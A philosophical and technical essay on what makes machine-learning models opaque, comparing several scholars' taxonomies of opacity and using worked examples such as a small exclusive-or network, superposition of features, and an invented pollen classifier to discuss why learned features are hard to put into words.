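# Opacity in machine-learning models and what later users and scientists need in order to understand them

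## What does it mean to call a model opaque, and opaque to whom?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These models translate text, read medical scans and sort particle collisions. Many work well even though nobody, including their makers, can explain how they get from an input to an output. Engineers and philosophers call such models opaque, or black boxes.

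When people call a model opaque, they can mean that they lack different things. A patient wants reasons for a diagnosis, and a scientist wants to know what the model has learned about the world. Someone who takes over a model years later, when its makers can't be reached, may want to check it or build on it. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on artificial intelligence apply "opaque" sometimes to the computations inside a model and sometimes to the model's relation to the world. Some use it to describe a property of the system, and others use it to describe the position of the person looking at it.

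### How a network gets its weights

The disputes mostly concern neural networks. A neural network is one long formula. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of simple units. In a common design each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products, adds one more constant, and passes the total on if it is above zero; otherwise it passes on zero. With a single layer of such "hidden" units between input and output, the formula is

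y = w · max(0, Wx + b) + c

where x is the input, y the output, and W, b, w and c hold all the numbers that training can adjust. People usually call the whole lot "the weights".

A very small network of this kind can compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Both hidden units add the two inputs, and the second also subtracts 1 from its sum. The output is the first unit minus twice the second. For the inputs 1 and 0, the hidden units give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. For 1 and 1, they give 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The network has nine weights, and a reader can work through the arithmetic by hand and see exactly why it works.

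Nobody makes a useful network by choosing its weights by hand. Imagine a network that names plants from microscope photographs of their pollen. The example is invented, but scientists do use such tools, and Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* mentions software that identifies fossil pollen. The developer chooses an architecture, meaning how many layers and units there are and how they connect. She collects data, say 40,000 photographs of grains, each labeled with its species by a specialist. She also picks an objective, a number called the loss that is high when the network gives the right species a low probability.

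Then an optimiser takes over. It starts from random weights, runs a small batch of photographs through the network, and works out for every weight which direction of change would lower the loss. It moves all the weights a little way in that direction:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. A negative number means the loss would fall. The formula subtracts the gradient to reduce the loss. The optimiser repeats this many thousands of times with fresh batches, usually in random order, until the network does well on photographs it did not train on.

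No one tells the network to count pores or examine the texture of the grain's wall. It may come to depend on these features, and also on the pink stain that one collection happened to use for its alder slides. The developer knows the optimiser line by line because she wrote or chose it, but she did not write the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Creel therefore counts at least two algorithms in a machine-learning system, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. The claim "we know the algorithm" is true of the first far more often than of the second.

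### Opaque to someone, at some time

Most later writers start from a definition by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all of the process's epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

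Humphreys's definition makes opacity relative to an agent, X, whereas the "received view" that Facchini and Termine describe in the technical literature treats it as an intrinsic property of a machine-learning system, a by-product of its complexity. On his definition, the nine-weight network above is opaque to a child who cannot multiply but clear to anyone who has just worked through it. Greif finds this relativity at two levels. Individuals differ in what they know and in what they want from a model, and a whole kind of agent, such as human beings, has limits on how much information it can process.

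What counts as a relevant element varies too. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs for the justification and another finds too trivial to write down. With the pollen network, a developer looking for a fault needs to know the optimiser's step size, but a museum that only wants trustworthy counts of birch probably doesn't. Someone who thinks a good track record is enough to justify reliance (a view philosophers call reliabilism) will count very few elements as relevant. The definition is therefore hard to apply until somebody specifies what the knowledge is for. It is then very strict, because ignorance of even one relevant element is enough for opacity.

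The time t matters most for anyone who comes later. When training ends, for example, the developer remembers that she threw out the blurred photographs and why she merged two species of willow into one class. Ten years later she may have forgotten or died, and someone may have deleted the training logs. The process would then be more opaque to everyone, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

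Essential opacity depends on what kind of being X is, not on the time t, and Humphreys wants readers to consider what people can do in practice as well as in principle. Suppose the pollen network has twenty million weights, which is small by present standards, and uses each at least once per photograph. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need at least 231 days to work through the calculation for a single grain. At the end she would know every number in it but might still not know which features of the grain led the network to classify it as alder.

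Creel disagrees with Humphreys on that last point. His 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, attributes opacity to computations that run too fast for people to follow or that have no explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Creel replies that speed doesn't make a computation opaque, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet anyone can understand it afterwards from the logs. Length is an obstacle, since checking some programs line by line would take more than a lifetime. She argues that even someone who could check every line might not see how the steps work together to produce the result, or how much each contributes.

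Humphreys points to one way that essential opacity can be removed. If mathematicians found an exact solution for equations that scientists can now only simulate, the route from model to result would no longer be opaque. Human nature would be the same, but the scientists would have replaced a process they could not follow with one they could. A network would lose its opacity in the same way if someone found a short and accurate description of what it computes. The definition of essential opacity does not tell us whether such a description exists for a given network.

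### Four ways to divide it up

Several authors have divided opacity into kinds, for different purposes. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, wrote about systems that rank and classify people and their messages, such as credit scoring and spam filters. She distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep the system secret, the public may lack the technical skill to read it, or the system may work on a scale and in a style that do not fit human reasoning. Each source needs a different remedy. If a vendor refuses to hand over the pollen network's weights, a contract or a court can help, and a curator who cannot program can hire someone who can, but neither step makes twenty million weights easier for a person to reason about.

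Creel asks what can remain opaque about a system to people who have both access to it and the training to understand it. She distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and people can lack it even with ordinary software. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, found coding errors only when they ran the same model through two standard packages and compared the results. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal this. Creel holds that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Neural networks support this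 claim well, because each unit does something simple that anyone can trace, while the rule the units carry out together remains unknown.

The philosopher Florian Boge makes a different distinction, between how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns how a network changes its function in response to data during training, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned from the data. He thinks reducing one need not reduce the other. Greif paraphrases how-opacity more loosely as ignorance of how a model operates, which also covers how the network works after training.

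Søgaard (2024) defines a related pair of terms more sharply in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A network is inference-opaque when human experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data.

The table compares the four schemes by what a person cannot tell. A dash means that the scheme has no separate category for it.

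| What the person cannot tell | Burrell | Creel | Boge | Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner conceals | secrecy | set aside | – | – |
| What only a specialist can read | lack of skill | set aside | – | – |
| By what rule the finished model turns inputs into outputs | scale | functional | "what", in part | inference-opacity |
| How code and hardware carried out the rule | – | structural and run | – | set aside |
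| How the data produced these weights | scale, not separated | run, arguably | "how" | training-opacity |
| What the model has picked up from the data | – | run, in part | "what" | – |

All four schemes count the third row as a problem, and it is the one most people have in mind when they say "black box". The schemes differ on the rows below it. Søgaard classes both of his kinds of opacity as what Creel calls functional opacity. That seems doubtful for training-opacity, since the order in which one machine processed the photographs on one occasion looks much more like a run. The label matters in practice because researchers can look for the rule in the finished weights at any time, but they can only know about a run if somebody kept a record of it.

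Boge and Søgaard also disagree about how special deep networks are. Boge takes what-opacity to be unique to them, but Søgaard observes that inference-opacity occurs in other kinds of large model. If Boge is right, what-opacity must mean something narrower than inference-opacity. For example, an analyst might establish that the pollen network responds to a speckled patch of a certain size, which would partly explain its outputs, and still not know whether the speckle is ornament on the wall of the grain or dust on one laboratory's lens.

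None of the four accounts covers information that has been lost. Burrell's first source of opacity requires someone who conceals, but much of what later users need has gone missing through no one's fault. Humphreys's definition handles this better than its successors do because it defines opacity relative to what an agent knows at a given time, so a model can become opaque as information about it is lost.

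### Does each kind of opacity have a single source?

Søgaard claims that each of his two kinds of opacity stems from only one of five common properties of deep networks. The networks are large, continuous (they compute with graded values, not just yes and no) and nonlinear (doubling an input need not double its effect). He also calls them instrumental, because nobody has assigned a meaning to their internal parameters, and incremental, because they learn from one small batch at a time, in a certain order.

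His test is to take a model that everyone finds clear, add one of the properties, and see whether it becomes opaque. His clear models are a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each clue separately and combines the results. Continuity does not make a model opaque, since Naive Bayes works with probabilities and people can follow it. Nonlinearity does not either, since decision trees are nonlinear, and so is an income tax with a threshold. The same is true of instrumentality, since a tree does not become opaque because it asks about a compound quantity, such as mass when the inputs are volume and density.

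Size can make a model's verdicts hard to explain. If a short film review contains eight favourable words and four unfavourable ones, one can explain the verdict by saying that the eight outweigh the four. With thousands of words on each side, no person could hold such an explanation in mind. Size does not produce training-opacity, however, because each number in even a huge Naive Bayes model is a simple statistic of the data that anyone could recompute. Incremental training can produce it even in a network with only two weights, which is easy to read. If thousands of examples nudged those weights in a random order that nobody wrote down, one cannot tell from the final values how each example affected them. Søgaard makes an exception for methods that provably reach the same result in any order, as one algorithm for growing decision trees does.

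Søgaard's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Adding one property at a time to a small model can show that a property is enough to cause opacity by itself, but not that the other properties contribute nothing in a large model that has all of them. In a large Naive Bayes classifier, the word "wonderful" changes the odds of a positive verdict by the same factor whatever else the review contains, whereas in a deep network the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Two models with equally many parameters can therefore differ greatly in how well users can understand them, and the difference comes from the nonlinearity. Søgaard anticipates the objection that the properties might interact. He replies that not every deep network has all five properties and that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque. He proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no such model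 exists, and acknowledges that he has no proof that size is the only sufficient source of opacity.

The hypothesis looks shaky. The rule "multiply x by 1 − x and then by 3.9" has one parameter. If we apply it a hundred times, each time to the previous answer, two starting values that differ in the tenth decimal place give unrelated series well before the hundredth round. An expert can state the rule, but can do little to explain why a particular x led to a particular y except run it again. Søgaard might reply that a hundred rounds make a long computation, and he does treat long chains of simple steps as a matter of size. But he introduces size as the number of parameters, and this rule has one parameter however many times we apply it.

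Training-opacity raises a different problem. By Søgaard's own account, the two-weight network's training history can't be recovered partly because nobody stored the order of the data. If the developer had stored it, along with the random starting weights, she could replay the training step by step. So incremental learning makes the finished weights uninformative about their origin, and without the missing records nobody can reconstruct it. For a large network, even a full record would be more than anyone could take in, so size does contribute to training-opacity, although Søgaard had excluded it.

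His result about size still implies that engineers will not make a large network clear merely by replacing its graded values with discrete ones or making its nonlinear parts linear. Removing weights helps only if the cut is drastic, because even a method that removes 95% of them leaves 50,000 in a network of a million.

Søgaard also asks what a network is opaque compared with. The usual alternative to the pollen classifier is a specialist with a microscope. She may be wrong about why a grain looks like alder to her, and she cannot list the slides she learned from. A laboratory can print out every multiplication in the network, but not what goes on in the specialist's head. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the specialist can answer questions and her colleagues share most of the concepts she uses to answer them.

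### Access is one thing, knowing what to expect is another

Much of the public argument about black boxes concerns transparency in the sense of access, meaning whether outsiders may see a system's code, data, weights or development history. (Creel uses "transparency" to mean knowledge, which requires more than access.) Complete access can still leave everyone puzzled. Even if the developer of the pollen network put all her files on a public server, nobody could tell from them, without running the network, what it would do with a grain crushed by the cover glass. One likely reason is superposition, in which a layer of a network represents more features of the input than it has units, so that a single unit may respond to several unrelated features.

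Intelligibility is missing here, and the philosopher Henk de Regt has given a usable criterion for it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context when they can tell in qualitative terms what will characteristically follow from it without doing the exact calculation. Physicists who know quantum mechanics well, for example, can anticipate how a particle will behave in front of two slits because they are familiar with the linearity of the basic equation. Elsewhere, diagrams and causal stories help scientists anticipate results in a similar way. De Regt was writing about theories, but his criterion also applies fairly easily to models. Like Humphreys's definition, it is relative to people, since one physicist can see at a glance what a student has to compute.

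De Regt's test and Søgaard's do not always give the same result. The enormous Naive Bayes classifier is inference-opaque, because nobody can survey the reasons for a particular output. But any reader can foresee one characteristic consequence without doing arithmetic: more praise in a review will raise the score. The model is therefore at least partly intelligible by de Regt's standard.

Intelligibility without access is harder to judge. A curator who has used a sealed copy of the pollen network for years may know that it mistakes folded birch grains for hazel and does badly with thick slides. She can predict what it will do without calculating, though she has never seen its weights. Whether this meets the criterion depends on what "follow from" requires. She predicts outputs from earlier outputs, as a sailor predicts weather from the colour of the sky, and she cannot look inside the model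 to learn when the pattern will break. This knowledge is better than nothing, and it may be all that many later users have.

### The developer, the museum and the botanist

The developer has access to everything and built most of it, but she does not know what rule the network learned. She cannot say whether the network depends on pores, wall texture or stain. If she did not save the random starting point and the order of the batches, she also cannot say how the weights came about. She can still experiment on the training process, though, more fully than anyone after her. If she suspects that the network relies on the pink stain, she can turn the photographs grey, train again and compare the results.

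Ten years later a museum uses the network to count pollen in cores of lake mud. It has the weights and a program that still runs, but the training photographs and the developer are gone. One year the share of birch in the counts drops by a third. The museum changed its camera that spring, so it needs to know whether the drop comes from the vegetation or the camera. It would help to know which cameras took the training photographs, how many birch grains they showed, and whether the developer ever tried a second camera and gave up. This information belongs to the network's design history (the developer's decisions, her reasons and the alternatives she rejected) and its training history. The weights may contain traces of both, but not in a form that a curator can consult. If the museum had kept old slides, it could photograph them with the new camera and learn something about the network's reliability,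 without understanding the network any better. What else it could do depends on whether it can only run the program or can also retrain the network or rebuild it from scratch.

The botanist's problem would remain even if the other two got everything they wanted. Suppose the network can separate two species of spruce whose grains specialists confuse, and he wants to learn how they differ. He needs to know which feature the network relies on, and he needs a reason to believe that this feature has to do with the spruces themselves. Creel reports that when researchers at Google had a network produce images of what it had learned to classify as a dumbbell, the images included arms, presumably because most of its training photographs showed someone lifting the dumbbell. Anyone could see that mistake because people already know what a dumbbell is, but nobody knows beforehand how the grains of the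 two spruces differ. If the network depends on a faint ridge, the ridge could be a real mark of the species or a fold left by one herbarium's method of drying specimens.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for this lack of evidence connecting what a model tracks with the phenomenon that scientists use it to study. In her view, link uncertainty, rather than the model's complexity, keeps scientists from using the model to understand the phenomenon. Before turning to her reply, *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) sets out the opposing view that a model can hardly help anyone understand its target if nobody understands the model. The spruce case partly supports both views. The botanist could test for a link without examining the network's inner workings. He could collect fresh grains from trees of known species, dry them in several ways and check whether the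 network still tells them apart. If it does, he has good evidence that the grains differ. But he still cannot describe how they differ, so a colleague with a microscope and no network could not use his discovery.

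## Why is it hard to put into words what a network has learned?

The botanist with the two spruces has a network that tells the species apart, but he wants a sentence he can send to his colleague, perhaps "in this species the air sacs meet the body of the grain at a sharper angle". Several obstacles could keep him from writing one. Nobody assigned a meaning to the network's parts, and a single unit may respond to several features at once. Botany may have no word for the feature that matters, or an accurate description may fill thousands of pages. These obstacles call for different remedies, and some are less serious than they look.

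### Nobody chose the parts to stand for anything

In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a model of a national economy out of tanks, pipes and valves. In the machine, later called the MONIAC, coloured water stood for money. Some of the income ran off as taxes and some as savings, and the rest flowed on as spending. Anyone who opened the tax valve could watch the spending fall. The machine is easy to put into words because Phillips started with concepts such as taxes and savings and built parts to represent them.

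Philosophers call a machine like this an analogue model, which Greif contrasts with computer models. The maker of an analogue model chooses each part for a property that should represent a particular aspect of the subject. A computer's basic operations have no such tie to the subject. The same additions and comparisons can make up a model of the weather or of a card game, and different sets of operations can make up the same model. Greif compares the parts of an analogue model to brush strokes, since a single stroke may already depict something, and the parts of a computer model to letters, which mean nothing until they form words. To find out what the parts of a computer model do, people have to start from the interpreted output and work backwards.

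In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) use an invented story to show how frustrating it can be to ask what part of a network means. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a program called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. The program is a network with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle, whose first output is 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself and that only the network as a whole assesses her. The bank adds that the same starting network, trained on other data, could have learned to guess people's political affiliation or favourite films.

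The argument seems too strong as a claim about all computer models. A programmer who writes a weather simulation chooses a variable to stand for the air pressure at each point on the map, just as Phillips chose his pipe. Greif could answer that the programmer chose the variable but not the additions and multiplications underneath it. That is fair, but it means the argument is much stronger for trained networks, which lack this middle level of named variables. The developer of the pollen network gave meanings to the inputs (the brightness of each pixel) and the outputs (the species), but not to anything in between.

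People can sometimes work out what part of a network represents even though nobody assigned it a meaning. Physiologists worked out that the heart pumps blood, though no one chose that function for it. Similarly, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly correspond to features such as curves.

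Cappelen and Dever argue that a network's states can have a meaning even if nobody chose it or knows it. They adapt the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to the naming, whatever the speakers believe. On their account, SmartCredit's outputs would be about credit risk because programmers trained the program to match scores given by human assessors. This is easier to accept for the output, which the programmers compared with human scores, than for a neuron in the fifth layer, which never had a target of its own. Even if the number 13,483 has a meaning because of its history, Lucie still doesn't know what that meaning is.

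Networks are harder to describe than the MONIAC because their parts aren't labeled, so somebody has to investigate what each part does. How hard that is depends on whether each part does only one job.

### Several features can share the same units

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how one neuron may respond to city names, date formats, program code and proper names, depending on the context. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

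Elhage and colleagues built very small networks to see how the sharing could work. They assume that a network represents each feature as a direction. A layer with two units produces two numbers, which one can plot as a point on a sheet of paper. Every feature has an arrow on the sheet, and when the feature is present in the input, the network adds that arrow to the point. To read a feature back, the network checks how far the point lies along the feature's arrow. In symbols,

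h = Wx

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

where x lists how strongly each feature is present, h is the point on the sheet, and x′ is the network's attempt to recover x. The columns of W are the arrows. The entries of WᵀW give the overlap between each pair of arrows, which for arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them.

Two arrows at right angles have an overlap of zero, so neither feature disturbs the reading of the other. A flat sheet has no room for a third arrow at right angles to both, but it can hold three arrows 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues found triangles like this among other arrangements. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. Suppose the pollen network stored a pore, a netted wall and a pink stain this way. With b set to zero, the readouts would be as follows.

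| Features present | Readouts for pore, net, stain | After the cut at zero |
|---|---|---|
| pore | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| pore and net | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| pore, net and stain | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the other two give false readings of −0.5, but the cut at zero removes them and the recovery is perfect. When two are present, the network still identifies the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The layer also maps different inputs to the same point. For example, a full-strength pore and net with a half-strength stain give the same point as a half-strength pore and net with no stain.

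Suppose someone inspects the units one at a time. If the pore's arrow lies along the first unit, the pore gives the two units the values 1 and 0. The net gives −0.5 and 0.87, and the stain gives −0.5 and −0.87. The hidden units can take negative values, which only the readout cuts off. The first unit rises by 1 for a pore and falls by 0.5 for a net or a stain. No botanical term covers that, because it isn't one property of the grain.

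The arrangement works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of three features occurred independently in one photograph out of a hundred, about 29,700 out of a million photographs would show at least one feature and only about 300 would show two or more. If each occurred independently in half the photographs, half of all photographs would show two or more, and the network would make errors on them.

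A short calculation shows why a network would learn to do this. For a model without the cut at zero, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The sum on the left is the price of storing features badly, and the sum on the right is the price of interference. With three equally important features, leaving one out costs 1. Three full-length arrows at 120 degrees cost 1.5, because each of the six ordered pairs adds 0.25. Shorter arrows bring the total down to 1 at best, so the model gains nothing by squeezing in the third feature. Once the cut at zero is there, negative interference is free whenever a single feature is present, and the triangle costs nothing in those cases.

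A model can learn to store more features than it has hidden units when those features are often absent. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two hidden units on five features of unequal importance. When the features were nearly always present, the model stored the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

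It is less certain how much of this happens in large networks, and the paper itself says it is very unclear what to generalise. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, concludes from the toy networks only that superposition occurs in at least some situations. A shortage of units also can't fully explain polysemantic neurons. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and others that random starting weights can produce such neurons even when there are more neurons than features. Making a network bigger may therefore not get rid of them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons for similar reasons and questions the assumption that each feature is a single direction. If some features are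 not, researchers who look only for directions will miss them.

Superposition mainly makes it hard to name units one by one, and researchers can still name a feature once they have found its direction. They use a method called dictionary learning to look for a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to account for a layer's response to any one input. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many features extracted from networks are much closer to having one meaning than single neurons are, and some causally affect what the model does. Other researchers try to design networks whose features are easier to find.

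Researchers who find the direction in a network's activations that represents a feature may still be unable to describe that feature in words. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that people can understand, but decided against it. They wanted the term to cover, for example, an important chemical structure that AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on even though chemists had never noticed it.

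### The words may not exist yet

Scientists who prepare data by hand choose properties they already have terms for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives the example of a psychiatrist who picks out cortical thickness from brain scans. A network that constructs its own features may learn quantities that have no clear meaning to a psychiatrist. Humphreys and Alvarado, whom Ratti quotes, even ask whether some of a network's representations might be unknowable to people.

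The philosopher Fazi (2020) argues in *Beyond Human* that what a deep network has learned is hard to explain because people and networks abstract in incommensurable ways, meaning that no common standard exists for comparing them. A person recognises a handwritten zero as something like an upright oval. A deep network learns from thousands of scans to recognise it by detecting complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels in tables of numbers. Fazi holds that no programmer would or could have abstracted these patterns. She also holds that explanation is a form of communication, which requires some shared experience, and that people and computing machines have none.

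She takes the term from Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who both argued in 1962 that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable. They took it from Greek mathematics, where it applies to lengths such as the side and diagonal of a square, which have no common unit, however small, that fits a whole number of times into both. The Greek case is a poor model for something beyond explanation, because mathematicians found another way to compare the two lengths, and the relation fits in a short sentence: the square on the diagonal has twice the area of the square on the side.

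Fazi concedes something close to this when she says that incommensurability makes comparison much harder but doesn't rule it out. She wants comparisons that respect the differences between people and machines, which is sensible but no longer supports the idea that nobody could ever put a network's features into words. Her example also contains more common ground than she allows. People wrote and labeled the zeros, and anyone can check which scribbles the network accepts. An interpreter can begin there even if the network has no experience of anything. Her other example, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, is harder to interpret this way because it trained by playing against itself, without human games.

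A related objection comes from Donald Davidson, who argued that we recognise something as a set of concepts only if we can translate a good part of it. Shane Denson has made this objection to Fazi's later work on language models. Fazi replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that such models construct "a representational world within" and do not refer to the world outside. Even if she is right, an inner world may still be translatable, since people can compare its parts with the texts that went in and the answers that come out. *Arity and Abstraction* distinguishes incommensurability from a far weaker claim that is easily confused with it, namely that two vocabularies may fail to match word for word, as when "umami" can be explained only by analogy.

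In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Google DeepMind researchers Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they propose coining new words for the machine's categories. Their best-known example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which surprised strong players. They suggest that the program may have based the move on a general pattern that human players had not thought of and still don't understand.

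Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word lets people refer to a complicated category without repeating a paragraph every time, and that they can combine it with other words, as "house" is combined in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word also makes people less likely to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was favourable, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather mark the word as the machine's own version of sentiment, so that readers expect it to differ from theirs. To coin such a word for a language model, they add an entry to its vocabulary and train the numbers that represent that entry, without changing any other weights.

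The paper's title uses the word "can't", but its argument supports only "can't conveniently". In response to the objection that existing words are enough, Hewitt and colleagues say that such words may be able to describe any concept, but that the description could be long and cumbersome. They also point out that having a word for something is different from understanding it. If the botanist called his mysterious feature "glimp", he could talk about glimp with his colleague, but neither would know what to look for under the microscope.

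Sciences coin words all the time, and it usually goes well. Pollen specialists call a long furrow in the wall of a grain a colpus, and students learn the word by looking at furrows. A word for a network's category can work the same way only if people can learn the category. There is some evidence that they can. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study by Schut and others, who extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held some kind of world championship title. This is evidence against the view that people are inherently unable to learn machine abstractions. It is weaker evidence of how many they can learn, because Schut and her colleagues looked specifically for concepts that people could learn, and those who learned them were among the best chess players in the world.

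### An accurate description may be too long

If what a network has learned can be described at length in ordinary words, the remaining difficulty is the length. A new word shortens the description only when it replaces a long passage that would otherwise recur. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the difficulty cannot be overcome for large language models, and that this is exactly why they are useful.

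Cheng compares language models with expert systems, the leading kind of artificial intelligence in the 1980s. To build an expert system, engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down what they said as rules of the form "if the patient has this, then conclude that", and had a computer apply the rules. Cheng argues by contradiction that no one can fully explain a language model. If someone could, there would be a set of rules that people can read and that describes the model's behaviour on every input. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so the rules can't cover everything the model does. Cheng concludes that the model's valuable abilities must lie in the part that no readable rules capture.

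The argument relies on two different meanings of "expert system". The term first means any set of readable rules, whoever or whatever produced it, but in the claim that expert systems are weaker, it means the systems that engineers built by interviewing people. Those systems fell short because specialists could not state enough of what they knew and engineers could not write enough of it down, which leaves open whether some other set of rules could match a language model.

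For some networks one can even say what the rules are. Take the nine-weight network that computes "exclusive or". Each of its two hidden units is either on or off, depending on whether its total is above zero. Writing s for the sum of the inputs, the whole network comes to three rules:

- If s is 0 or less, the output is 0.
- If s is above 0 but no more than 1, the output is s.
- If s is above 1, the output is 2 − s.

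Any network made of such units can be written as a list of rules, with one rule for each combination of units that are on. The rules give the same output as the network for every input, but there can be far too many to write down. A network with 100 hidden units could need up to 2¹⁰⁰ rules, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Large language models contain other kinds of operation, so this method does not apply to them directly. But a language model accepts inputs of limited length, and a computer stores every number with a limited number of digits, so a complete list of inputs, each with the model's probabilities for the next word, exists in principle. A person could read any line of this list, but the whole list would be too long to write down or use.

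Cheng partly admits this when discussing Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox with effortless skill. The right cut depends on many things at once, including the angle of the wrist, the wear on the blade and the gap between the bones. Cheng grants that in theory one could write the apprentice a manual thick enough to cover every case, but says that in practice this is impossible. Cheng later calls complete verbal description impossible in principle, because language is discrete while the model inside the practitioner is continuous. These claims conflict, and the practical one is better supported, because discrete symbols can describe continuous things exactly. For example, the equation x² + y² = 1 specifies all of the infinitely many points on a circle.

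One could repair the argument by restricting "fully explained" to rules short enough for people to write and use. The argument would then also need the premise that nobody will ever produce usable rules much better than those of the 1980s, even by studying trained networks instead of interviewing specialists. That may be true, but the old failures don't establish it. Even if it is true, the argument would show only that usable rules miss some of what a model does, not that they miss the valuable part. The part they miss could just as well include the model's odd mistakes.

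The so-called Complexity Gap Theorem, which Cheng mentions only in passing, gives better support for the worry about length. According to the theorem, any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. If that holds for a given network, its users have to choose between a short explanation and one that is right for every input. The theorem, as Cheng reports it, doesn't establish how many inputs the simpler explanation gets wrong or whether anyone cares about them. Most museums, for example, would be satisfied with an explanation of the pollen network that failed only on grains crushed beyond recognition.

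Even a complete description of a network may also fail to make it understandable. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped the entire nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but that the map has not been enough to understand the worm in any meaningful way. Ratti describes a similar difficulty in cancer genomics. Biologists explain a disease by describing the molecules involved and how they interact. Such an explanation becomes harder to grasp as it includes more components, whereas machine-learning models tend to do better with more features. He argues that it is impossible to translate a good model into this kind of explanation, but adds that this matters only for some purposes. A scientist who only wants to sort tumours into molecular types can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, and doesn't need an account of how the model's parts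 fit together.

### Understanding without words

Scientists understand a good deal that they would struggle to put into a sentence. In the triangle of features, for example, no one could work out from the sentence "three features share two units" what happens when two of the features occur together. The equation with WᵀW gives the exact answer, and the picture of three arrows gives most of it at a glance, since two of the arrows together point directly away from the third. Elhage and colleagues also noticed that, under simple assumptions, their equations resemble a physics problem in which charges on a sphere repel one another. Someone who knows the physics can guess, without calculating anything, that the arrows will spread out as evenly as they can. The ability to make such a guess is very nearly what de Regt means by intelligibility. Researchers have also used trigonometric formulas to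 describe how a small network adds numbers on a clock face, and the formulas do this far better than any paraphrase.

These successes involve tiny networks, whose equations are short. The pollen network has twenty million weights, so its full equation is no more helpful than the full list of rules. The reply therefore counters the assumption that we can't understand what is hard to put into words, but it doesn't show that every network has a compact equation or a revealing picture.

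People also learn from examples and practice. Cheng notes that no geometric term gives the exact shape of a watermelon, but anyone can tell that it is more like a cantaloupe than a banana. So the botanist could send his colleague two hundred photographs sorted by the network to look at until she begins to see the difference. If she can then sort grains from other collections with her own microscope, she has learned something about spruces, even if neither of them can say what it is.

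Cheng uses Cook Ding to show that valuable skill can't be explained, but a man who can tell where the next joint will be before he reaches it surely understands something about oxen. He just can't leave that understanding to people he never meets. An equation or a diagram can still be useful after fifty years in a drawer, whereas learning a skill takes a teacher, or at least examples to practise on. The museum that inherited the pollen network no longer has the photographs that could have served as those examples.

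## Do verbal descriptions of networks hold up when they are tested?

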